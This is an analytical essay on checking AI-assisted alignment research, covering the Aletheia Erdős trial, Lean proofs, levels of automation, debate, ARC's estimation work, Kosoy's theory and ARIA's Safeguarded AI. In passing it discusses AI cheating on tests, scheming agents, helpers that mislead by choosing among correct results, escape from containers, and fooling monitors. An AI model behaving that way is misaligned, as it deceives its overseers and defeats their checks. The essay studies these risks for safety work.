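Aletheia's trial on Erdős's problems gives some idea of what checking costs and what it can miss. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran the agent on all 700 problems that Bloom's catalogue then listed as open. The answers were in prose, so people had to check them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report the results:

| Stage | Number |
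|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its own checking part let through as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended question | 13 |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the thirteen include solutions that Aletheia only found in older papers, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The number of new solutions fell as people searched the literature, from nine at one point to five in the trial's report and four in Feng and colleagues' later paper on Aletheia. The experts thought none of these deserved a research paper of its own. The underlying model was substantially weaker than the one the team had by January 2026, so the figures are weak evidence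 of how often today's systems go wrong.

They are more useful as evidence about checking. Aletheia's own checker had approved all 137 flawed answers, so an AI's approval of its own work can't replace a check that people have independent reason to trust. People caught the flaws, but this required a team of mathematicians to cut the list to 27 candidates and specialists to examine those. That labour uses up part of B, the amount of work people can do before superhuman AI arrives. Feng and colleagues observe that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually count the successes but not the hours people spend on answers that turn out to be wrong. If checking takes more time than the correct answers save, the help reduces B.

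The other 50 technically correct answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Usually Aletheia had read a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense, because nobody had given it the catalogue's conventions. Feng and colleagues found that it tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen at once that Erdős couldn't have meant it. In other cases the question itself was wrong. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the catalogue lists as number 75, but outside experts then pointed out that it wasn't the intended problem. Erdős had misstated the question in one of his papers, and the catalogue had copied it accurately.

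A complete Lean proof would close most of the gap between 200 candidates and 13, because Lean's kernel rejects every flawed argument. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that translated into Lean a paper that grew out of one of the 13 results, claims that such a proof closes the gap entirely. But if Lean had rejected all 137 flawed answers and accepted the 63 correct ones, with every question stated as Aletheia understood it, only about one in five accepted proofs would have answered the question people were asking.

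If people write the formal statement before the AI starts, as they did for Comparator and for *LeanMarathon*'s system, the AI can't pick an easier reading, but whoever writes the statement can still make a mistake. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind library of 7,559 statements in Lean, in which contributors have so far corrected 291 that didn't mean what they should. More than four-fifths of the errors arose in translation into Lean. Others came from informal statements that were incomplete or wrong. The library's maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and when people look into the results, they mostly find faulty statements, so a surprising proof is a good reason to recheck the formal statement.

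A statement that people have already examined is very useful when someone announces a major result. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have inverses, so a Lean proof could quickly confirm a counterexample announced in 2026. But new fields don't come with vetted statements. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that when Kevin Barreto announced an AI system's Lean proof of that problem, nobody could tell at first whether it settled the intended version, because the catalogue's wording was vague.

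*AI4SLT* (2026) comes closer to the mathematics that alignment theorists use. It describes AI-written Lean proofs in statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on some examples will do on new ones. Three of the statements that the AI agent was trying to prove were false, and the AI had missed this in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. Failed proofs can alert people to a false statement, but there is no such warning when a statement is true but isn't the one they meant. The developers call a successful proof of a misstated goal the most dangerous failure they encountered, and advise people to review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

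People can also verify a result before they understand it. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, an automated prover, put it into Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards, which puzzled them because Lean had accepted the result. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked. They had been right to believe the theorem but, for a while, wrong about why it was true. This does no harm if they only want the theorem, but an alignment researcher who plans to adapt a proof to the next system needs to know how it works.

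### How much of alignment can people check?

Carlsmith distinguishes three broad kinds of research by how people evaluate them. The easiest to judge is work that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Next is normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a theory fits the data and whether its predictions come true. Conceptual work is the hardest, because neither experiments nor formal methods settle whether it is good, and people can only think about the argument and form an opinion, as they do in philosophy. These categories depend on the available evidence rather than the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but people could test its predictions, so it isn't conceptual work in this sense.

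Alignment includes all three. Even a numerical score is a reliable check only if raising it means making progress, and AI systems can raise scores without making progress. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Lean can check the theorist's proof, but her choice of formula is conceptual work. Other conceptual work includes describing dangers that nobody can yet test for and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe to release.

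Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on that last decision. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they do it. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment includes many of these. Developers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible, so they study substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and have to judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere.

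Combining the evidence is a separate difficulty, and checking each piece doesn't remove it. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new agent isn't scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Beforehand, you thought it as likely as not that the agent was scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds halve ten times and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But perhaps all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Say that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the reassuring results just as easily as an honest one. The odds of scheming are then

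0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1 to 1,

which is a chance of about 9%, some ninety times higher. Every paper may be free of mistakes. The error lies in counting them as ten separate reasons for confidence, and no check on the individual papers would find it.

Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Training also rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment people might discover them only after releasing a misaligned system.

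Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Alignment researchers also have advantages over biologists, because they can read and alter any number inside the model they are studying and run the experiment again. He thinks this more checkable work could help with research that is harder to check, because people can test methods of judging arguments, for example by planting errors in philosophical papers and seeing which reviewing methods catch them. Companies will also want AI that does good biology and physics, so commercial pressure should help solve some evaluation problems, although mistakes in those fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment.

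This is a good argument for starting with checkable work, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments, using questions that specialists can answer and other people can't. It is a weaker argument for expecting checkable work to be enough. People can plant only errors that they or an AI have thought of, and the worry is about errors that nobody anticipates. Successful experiments would show that a reviewing method works on problems with known answers. People would still have to make another fuzzy judgement about whether it also works on superhuman research.

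### What a check leaves out

People can check only what a helper gives them. If an AI reviewer reports a gap in a safety argument, people can look at the gap, but if it reports no gaps, they have no comparably simple way to confirm that. The Erdős trial had the same asymmetry. A claim that somebody has already solved a problem is easy to confirm from the reference, but a claim that a solution is new can be overturned whenever someone finds an earlier one. A passing remark from 1981 turned out to answer one of the thirteen problems, though its authors seem not to have realised that they were answering Erdős.

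A misaligned helper can also influence people by choosing among correct results. Suppose the theorist asks a model for the design of an agent, together with a Lean proof that the agent never disables its off switch. Many designs may satisfy her formula. The model could give her one with another property she would never accept, and the proof would still be correct because her formula doesn't mention that property. A helper can influence people in the same way by selecting evidence. Bowkis and colleagues consider letting an agent pick a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but people would then have to trust its judgement of which papers matter.

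She could remove most of this influence by stating the theorem herself and learning only whether Lean accepted a proof. A misaligned system could then do little to steer her except withhold the proof. But people working on alignment theory rarely know exactly which theorem they want. If the system can also suggest theorems, it becomes far more useful but regains its influence over what she does next.

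Finally, checking a result doesn't make it safe to run the system that produced it. Running a SAT solver carries little risk, but a highly capable agent might try to escape its machine while it works, and people couldn't tell from a valid proof what else it had done. Adamczewski and Bloom keep the AI and Comparator in separate containers without network access, and let only the text of the proof leave the AI's container. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* also relies on both a box and proofs. People who use an unaligned system this way don't have to trust its answers, but they do have to trust the container, and they would need far better evidence that the container is secure for a superhuman AI than for today's agents.

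## Is a method unaided if AI systems run inside it?

Suppose the theorist finishes her off-switch proof without using any software. A company then builds the agent she described by training a neural network, and uses a second network to monitor it for signs of trouble. She devised the method without help from AI, but AI systems carry out much of it. Every method of aligning machine-learning systems involves AI, because people have to train or run the system they want to align. "Unaided" therefore can't mean "without machine learning".

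People can find a method unaided even if running it requires AI. A team that included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike described the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, when no language model could have suggested it to them. The method uses a second neural network, called a reward model, which learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, and the reward model supplied the feedback for the rest of its practice.

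The claim that humans need AI's help to align AI could be about running a method or finding one. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people won't be able to judge what a much smarter system does, which is a reason to think humans need AI to run a method. Carlsmith worries that human researchers are too few and too slow, which is a reason to think they need AI to find one. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

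### Four levels of automation

Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024), in *Automation collapse*, sort plans for automating alignment by who writes the method and how people check it. They treat a method as an algorithm that takes in data and produces safe, highly capable AI systems, and they distinguish four levels:

- Level 1: People write the algorithm and AI fills in many of the details. People are confident that those details can't make the algorithm unsafe.
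- Level 2: AI writes the algorithm, perhaps starting from a rough human idea. People judge it by testing the systems it produces.
- Level 3: AI writes the algorithm, and people also study how it works, reading the AI's explanations and mathematics.
- Level 4: People trust the AI to know when it is right and don't check its results.

Irving and his co-authors set Level 4 aside because it needs more capable AI than plans for automated alignment usually start with. They put several methods that use language models at Level 1, including scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. Under this classification, people can count as having devised a method even if running it takes millions of answers from a language model.

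Their main argument is that Level 2 reduces to Level 1. In a Level 2 plan, an AI agent called the controller does the research. It works in an environment where it can train models, generate data and collect ratings from people, and a set of experiments tests whatever it produces. If the controller invents a new training method and models trained that way pass every test, people still need a reason to believe those models are safe.

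Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. At Level 2 nobody studies the research itself, so people have to rely on the process. They need good reason to think that this controller, in this environment, with these tests, would not let an unsafe model through. If they have good reason to trust this arrangement, which people designed, they have already written an algorithm that outputs safe AI, with the controller filling in the details, which is Level 1. If they don't, they can work out afterwards what the controller did and why the result should be safe, which is Level 3.

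A defender of Level 2 might say that the tests needn't be perfect, because the controller won't search hard enough to find models that pass by cheating. She would then have to argue that its search is limited enough, and this argument would again be about the human-designed arrangement.

Irving, Korbak and Hilton think automation could still make research much faster, so they don't reject it. But they conclude that people should first write a safety case, an argument that the arrangement would catch an unsafe model, and ask whether the same argument would support something simpler. For example, if people trust the controller to devise "honeypots", situations that tempt a misaligned model to misbehave where people can see it, they might be able to train one model to attack another in this way without giving any agent a whole research environment. A simpler arrangement is easier to analyse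 and secure, and it may work with weaker models, so people could start using it earlier.

Level 3 avoids the collapse but makes people's work harder. A controller might try paraphrases of a harmless request until one makes a model behave badly. That shows somebody can trick the model, but it is poor evidence that the model has bad aims. To tell a tricked model from one with bad aims, people have to understand in detail how the controller made the honeypot and whether anything like it would occur in normal use.

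One reader who commented on the essay asked how people at Level 1 become confident that the AI's details are harmless. They must either test the details or study them, so the division between Levels 2 and 3 seems to reappear inside Level 1. The same reader asked why Level 3 doesn't collapse as well. Another reader's comment suggests that it does. If people accept an AI's written argument for safety, their acceptance is evidence of safety only if they have reason to think they would have noticed a mistake, and that reason can't come from the argument itself. I think this is right, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people would notice. Anything short of full trust therefore depends on an argument that people have to make themselves, although at Level 3 it may be an argument about their own ability as reviewers.

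Another complaint was that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, doesn't fit the scheme because it produces explanations rather than AI systems. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't affect the collapse.

The collapse concerns how much scrutiny a plan needs but doesn't settle who deserves credit for the result. If the controller invents a new training method, AI found that method, even if humans wrote the entire safety case. Anthropic's automated researchers, which devised ways to correct known faults in other models, are a small example.

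Level 2 makes the line between finding a method and running it harder to draw. In ordinary training, people write a procedure that searches for good network weights, while in a Level 2 plan the procedure they write searches for good training methods. If "the method" means the whole arrangement, the controller only runs inside it, but if it means the training method that comes out, the controller found it. One way to decide is to ask whether the AI's part would count as alignment research if a person did it. Adjusting a weight by a thousandth would not, but inventing a training method would.

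### From gradient descent to debate

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is the easiest component to classify. It repeatedly changes each weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w),

where the loss measures the network's errors and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a "network" that multiplies its input by a single weight, and suppose that it should turn 2 into 6. The loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6). If w starts at 1 and η is 0.05, the slope is −16, so w rises to 1.8. The next step takes it to 2.28, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. A large model has billions of weights, but the rule is the same. Gradient descent makes no judgement that anyone could trust or distrust. People do have to judge whether a low loss in training means good behaviour elsewhere, and nothing in the rule helps with that.

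A solver can sometimes answer that question by proving that a network has some property on every input in a given range. Many networks consist of neurons that output a weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is either on or off, and once we fix which ones are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons that compute 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, and an output that adds them together. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. If only the first neuron is on, the output is 2x − 1, and if only the second is on, it is 1 − 2x. Both expressions are at most 1 for every x in the range. The neurons are never both on, and if both are off, the output is 0, so the output never exceeds 1.

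With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a solver has to rule out most of them in bulk. In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that could prove properties of networks this size, taken from a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Today's language models are vastly larger, and nobody has a formula for "does not deceive its user". Where the technique does work, people rely on the solver to carry out a deduction, not to make a judgment. If the solver outputs a certificate, they can check that instead of relying on the solver's deduction.

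Sparse autoencoders are more contentious because they are learned. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger dictionary, which it learns by minimising

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features).

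The second part penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

Such an experiment can confirm what one feature does, but the dictionary might still be a poor account of the model as a whole. The reconstruction is never perfect, and a dangerous plan could be in the part the autoencoder leaves out. Nobody has a well-established theory of which division into features is right. People rely on a sparse autoencoder to show them the parts that matter, even though they don't rely on it for a verdict.

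A dictionary may have millions of entries, which is too many for people to label, so researchers have language models do it. OpenAI tried this in 2023 on all 307,200 neurons of one version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as similes. A second run of GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real responses, with 1 being a perfect match. Just over a thousand neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

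Because the labels are scored, this method does more than ask for GPT-4's opinion. But a label can predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text and still miss what it does in a rare situation, which might be the one that matters for safety. People can check a sample of the labels but have to trust the labelling model for the rest. If a human researcher spent her days working out what parts of a network do, we would certainly call that alignment research.

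Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a form of scalable oversight, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person relies on their arguments to decide who won. Suppose one debater says that a program with a million lines of code is safe. The other replies that line 40,112 sends passwords to an outside server. The first disputes this, and they narrow the argument until the person only has to read one line. Developers train the debaters to win, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

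The person doesn't trust either debater to be honest, but she does trust that their rivalry will bring any important flaw to her attention and that she will recognise it. Either assumption could be wrong. A dishonest debater might give an argument with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest debater might know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. *Automation collapse* lists this problem of "obfuscated arguments" among the worries that a safety case must address. Similarly, Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists expect methods that prevent malicious behaviour to break down once people with untrusted advisers can't recognise such behaviour when someone points it out. People would then be unable to tell an AI assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

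Debate is plainly a form of AI assistance, even though people invented it without AI. The term "unaided method" can describe only how debate was invented.

### ARC's search for mechanistic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded and now runs again, is looking for a way to predict rare disasters before one happens. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a plan in which developers build a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not, then train the model to make catastrophes as unlikely as possible. To do this, they need to know how likely a catastrophe is. If the true chance is one in a trillion, developers who run the model on a billion random inputs and count the catastrophes will probably see none.

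Knowledge of a network's structure can make the estimate far cheaper. Suppose that the detector raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the chance of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Discovering this by counting alarms would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate chances. Real networks will have much more complicated structure, and ARC wants a general way to use that structure.

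ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from how the network works rather than from a sample of its behaviour. The term has no formal definition. As an example, suppose that a network takes n binary digits as input, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when n is large, because the trials show the output for only a hundred inputs and the analysis has not yet found a reason to expect the same from the others. If the network does always output 1, its structure should explain why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well on the inputs people inspect and badly on the others.

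No person would have to understand the explanations, because an estimating algorithm would read them. According to ARC, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A second algorithm would produce it during training, recording structure as it appears in the weights. If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total computation only doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, gives another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If the same can happen to a network, inspecting it after training may be hopeless.

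One commenter asked Christiano what such an explanation would look like for a chess program. He replied that it would never contain the statement that the program is trying to win. But an estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game should be lower if it had decided not to try. He hopes to detect attempts to take power in the same way, by estimating the chance that an investigation would uncover something terrible.

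ARC is a long way from doing this for a language model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with simple, untrained networks that have random weights. The method tracks the statistical properties of the inputs layer by layer, and for wide networks it beats sampling without running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction, where the inductive step, still to come, is to handle training. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Of the three discussed in detail, ARC fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

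Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. One critic, quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argued that ARC can't explain anything interesting until it solves "capacity allocation", roughly the problem of deciding what to include in an explanation of limited length. The reply was that ARC's plan has since become more concrete and no longer seems to need a solution. ARC hasn't yet worked out a case with a trained network large enough to settle that disagreement.

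This theory-first route uses AI heavily, both to find its method and to run it. Christiano writes that ARC's researchers already use "extensive AI assistance", and he is hiring an "automation lead" to automate ARC's work as quickly as possible. He still thinks people should do much of the thinking now. In a crisis, AI might speed everything up while its conceptual research remained "slop", and people might not understand its solutions in time to use them.

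Once the method exists, gradient descent would find the explanations. That creates no new problem of trust if the estimator is sound, although heuristic arguments can be wrong, as *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges. The catastrophe detector does create one. ARC's example of a detector is a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether an output is suspicious, and ARC concedes that a smarter model could fool them. ARC has a separate, less developed plan for that problem. Until that plan works, people can use the estimator to predict very precisely how often the detector will raise an alarm, but they will have to trust the language models to judge which outputs deserve one.

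### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's programme comes closer to the traditional picture of unaided theory. Will Petillo writes in his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that everyday language about goals and motives lets anyone join in, but turns disagreements into "a clash of intuitions". Kosoy wants definitions precise enough for theorems. Many of the theorems she is after bound an agent's regret, which is the reward the best available strategy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If regret after T steps is at most √T, the agent falls short by at most 100 units in 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. After a million steps, the average is at most 0.001. The agent therefore eventually does almost as well per step as if it had known the best strategy from the start.

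Bounds of this kind usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the real world some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that learns by trying everything will eventually make one. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound without that assumption by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an adviser. The proof assumes that the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes, and it covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

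In that theorem, the help goes in the opposite direction from scalable oversight. The adviser could be a person, and then the AI relies on human judgement while people rely on no AI except the agent itself. But the theorem is about an idealised learning algorithm, so somebody would have to show that a real agent resembles it closely enough. Kosoy's later work on "infra-Bayesianism" tries to weaken one unrealistic assumption, that the agent's hypotheses include an exact description of the world. Roughly, the agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst member of each set. Kosoy published a paper on it in April 2025 and another on a related form of learning that June.

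Kosoy's hope of finishing in time depends on recruiting more people. She published video lectures on the agenda in 2024 and gauged interest in a mentorship programme in early 2025. ARC, by contrast, is looking for someone to automate its research. A language model could still prove one of Kosoy's lemmas, and a proof assistant such as Lean could check it. Neither would change the plan, in which people find the theory and AI appears at the end as the agent the theory describes.

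### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and his co-authors gave a third approach its name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that an AI system should come with a three-part proof of safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

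Dalrymple led an attempt to put this into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. Under the original plan from early 2024, powerful AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that required such proofs. Part of the money was to pay a specialised team to develop AI that could do the modelling and proving. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled that part shortly before applications closed because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected companies to supply most of the necessary abilities anyway.

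Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into software tools that let "fleets of AI agents" write models, specifications and proofs. A small trusted program checks the proofs, and people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

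Some of the proofs would depend on neural certificates, which show how learned and programmed parts can work together. Suppose that every minute a controller halves the difference x between a room's temperature and the desired one, and let V = x². V then falls to a quarter of its value every minute, and since V is zero only at the desired temperature, the room must approach that temperature. A function that falls like this is called a Lyapunov function. Nobody can work one out by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but people can train a second network to act as one, then use a solver to prove that its value falls throughout the relevant range. People don't have to trust the second network, because the solver checks the only property they need from it.

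AI would also help people decide what to prove. Ammann wants tools that help them put their goals into words, look for hidden assumptions and find surprising cases that a specification allows. A proof checker can't judge whether a specification is good enough, so people who use AI to decide that are relying on the AI's judgement. She acknowledges that how much the programme can get out of AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

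The programme has also moved away from aligning superhuman AI. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA had also hoped that companies might not make risky AI openly available, and says events have proved it wrong. It now gives priority to cybersecurity, and invited proposals until July 2026 for building and attacking verified components. This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. But a proof that an AI-written firewall is secure is not evidence about the aims of the AI that wrote it. *Safeguarded AI* is due to finish at the end of 2027. If it succeeds, the products of unaligned AI would be safer to use, but the AI would still be unaligned.

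### The three programmes under the three tests

How the programmes do on the tests in the earlier sections depends on whether we apply each test to finding the method or to running it. For the test about kind of tool, the table distinguishes learned software from programmed software.

| Programme and activity | Kind of tool | Who supplied the ideas | Can people check the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
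| ARC, finding | AI help: researchers use language models extensively | People devised the approach; AI's share of the work is growing | Yes, for theorems and for estimates on small networks |
| ARC, running | AI help: learned explanations, and perhaps language models as detectors | People for the procedure, training for the explanations | Not by reading the explanations; the detector needs trust |
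| Kosoy, finding | Unaided, unless researchers take ideas or proofs from learned tools | People | Yes, for proofs; the assumptions need human judgement |
| Kosoy, running | Only the learning agent itself | People | Only if the real agent meets the theorem's assumptions |
| *Safeguarded AI*, finding | Unaided at first; ARIA wants AI to be able to extend the tools | People | Yes, though whether the approach is sufficient needs human judgement |
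| *Safeguarded AI*, running | AI help: agents write models, specifications and proofs | Shared between people and agents | Yes, for proofs; world models and specifications need careful human review |

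## What evidence would show that people had done the work unaided?

Suppose in 2035 a team like Kosoy's publishes a complete theory of safe AI and claims to have taken no ideas or proofs from learned tools. A judge could ask for a record of the tools the team used. She could also find out how far comparable researchers got without AI, or ask other people to repeat the work without it.

A record can show what help the team had, but not whether the team needed it. Comparing work done with and without a tool can show how much difference the tool makes on average, for people and problems like those in the study. Only repeating the work without AI gives direct evidence of whether people could have reached this particular result unaided, and that is usually the hardest to arrange.

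### A trial with and without tools

Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) compared people's work with and without AI in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, a study run between May and August 2025. They gave seven people six problems with proofs in ordinary mathematical language and asked them to write each statement and proof in Lean. Participants did three problems in a week with "no tools" and the other three in a week with any AI tools they liked, in random order. The problems differed between the weeks because participants would no longer be new to a proof they had already translated, and the team matched the two sets for difficulty.

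With tools, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to get both the statement and the proof right. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 42 attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 50 points. Tools made no detectable difference to how long people took.

In the "no tools" week, participants still had a text editor and Lean, which they needed because the task was to write something Lean would accept. But Lean comes with tactics that find proofs automatically. One of these, called omega, settles many statements about whole numbers. When participants asked what else counted as a tool, the organisers replied that language models did, as did anything designed specifically to help with mathematics, but Google search did not. That wording ruled out Mathematica, which few people would now call AI, but allowed Google, which had been putting AI-written summaries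 above some of its search results since 2024.

The trial therefore measures what language models and specialised mathematical aids add to Lean and Google. One participant most missed LeanSearch, which finds theorems in Lean's library from a description in ordinary language. Somebody who counts every program that searches for an answer as AI would say that the participants had AI help in both weeks, so the trial has no unaided condition. The trial also tested only the translation of proofs the participants already had, so the results don't show whether they would have discovered those proofs.

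### Claude agents against 28 researchers

An Anthropic experiment comes closer to alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents try to fix ten failures in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents found better fixes than the 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures.

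Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The team then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.081, or about 0.43. If it scores zero on any one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

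The agents' best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, with the lowest result for flattery and the highest for exploiting loopholes in a task. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven failures that people had worked on. On three of the seven, every human idea that wasn't disqualified scored zero or less.

Those zeros are partly due to the rules. The researchers described their methods in writing, the team implemented them, and no researcher could revise a method after seeing its score. The agents worked in groups of five for up to two days and usually tried well over a hundred methods for each failure. They saw the score of every attempt, so they could repair a method that did nothing on one benchmark.

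For this reason Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In that division, people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and chance adds a normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points too high on average.

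Even without that bias, the agents' speed would show only how long the job takes agents, while the necessity claim depends on W, the amount of work the job takes people. To estimate W, someone would have to let people work as the agents did. If each of the 28 researchers made one attempt a day, they could make 150 attempts at each of the seven failures in about eight working weeks. If they still did worse than the agents, that would be some evidence that people need AI for this kind of work.

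People did find the main idea in one case, deception. The best human proposal and the agents' best method both train a model to answer under pressure the same way it answers without pressure, and both cite earlier work on that approach. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper. The agents' success therefore relied a good deal on published human ideas, which the agents could combine and test much faster than people could.

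The human researchers weren't strictly unaided either. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, as long as the concept was their own. This rule applies the contribution test again and is hard to enforce. The company that recruited the researchers tracked their time and checked their proposals for originality, and a second expert reviewed each one. These checks can catch copied text, but not a concept that a chatbot suggested.

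### What a record can contain

Feng and colleagues suggest documenting such help with "human-AI interaction cards". A card lists, in order, what people asked an AI system to do and what it produced, with a link to the full prompts and answers. The card for the eigenweights paper lists three exchanges. A reader who disagrees with the Level C label on Lee and Seo's paper can use that paper's card to judge for herself.

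Cards suit short exchanges. The team made a card for another paper, which generalised one of Erdős's problems, but found the interaction too messy to replicate exactly. Under the minimum standard they propose, authors would publish the most important prompts and answers whenever AI's part was essential, but there is no such minimum for papers that are primarily human. A team that claimed to have worked unaided would presumably classify its paper as primarily human, so the standard leaves out the papers our judge would most want to examine.

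People also have reasons to misreport. Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians can attract publicity by exaggerating AI's part in their work. A team that wanted to prove that people can align AI alone would be tempted to understate it. Even without such a motive, people leave things out. Collins and colleagues asked participants which AI tools they had used and had them record their screens. The recordings showed tools that some participants had not listed.

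One recording shows why the finished work is a poor guide to how much AI helped. A participant consulted several AI tools about a problem on remainders and accepted a large block of generated code, then deleted most of it and wrote a much simpler proof using omega, almost without help. The final file contains very little AI-written text, though the participant may have learned something from the discarded versions.

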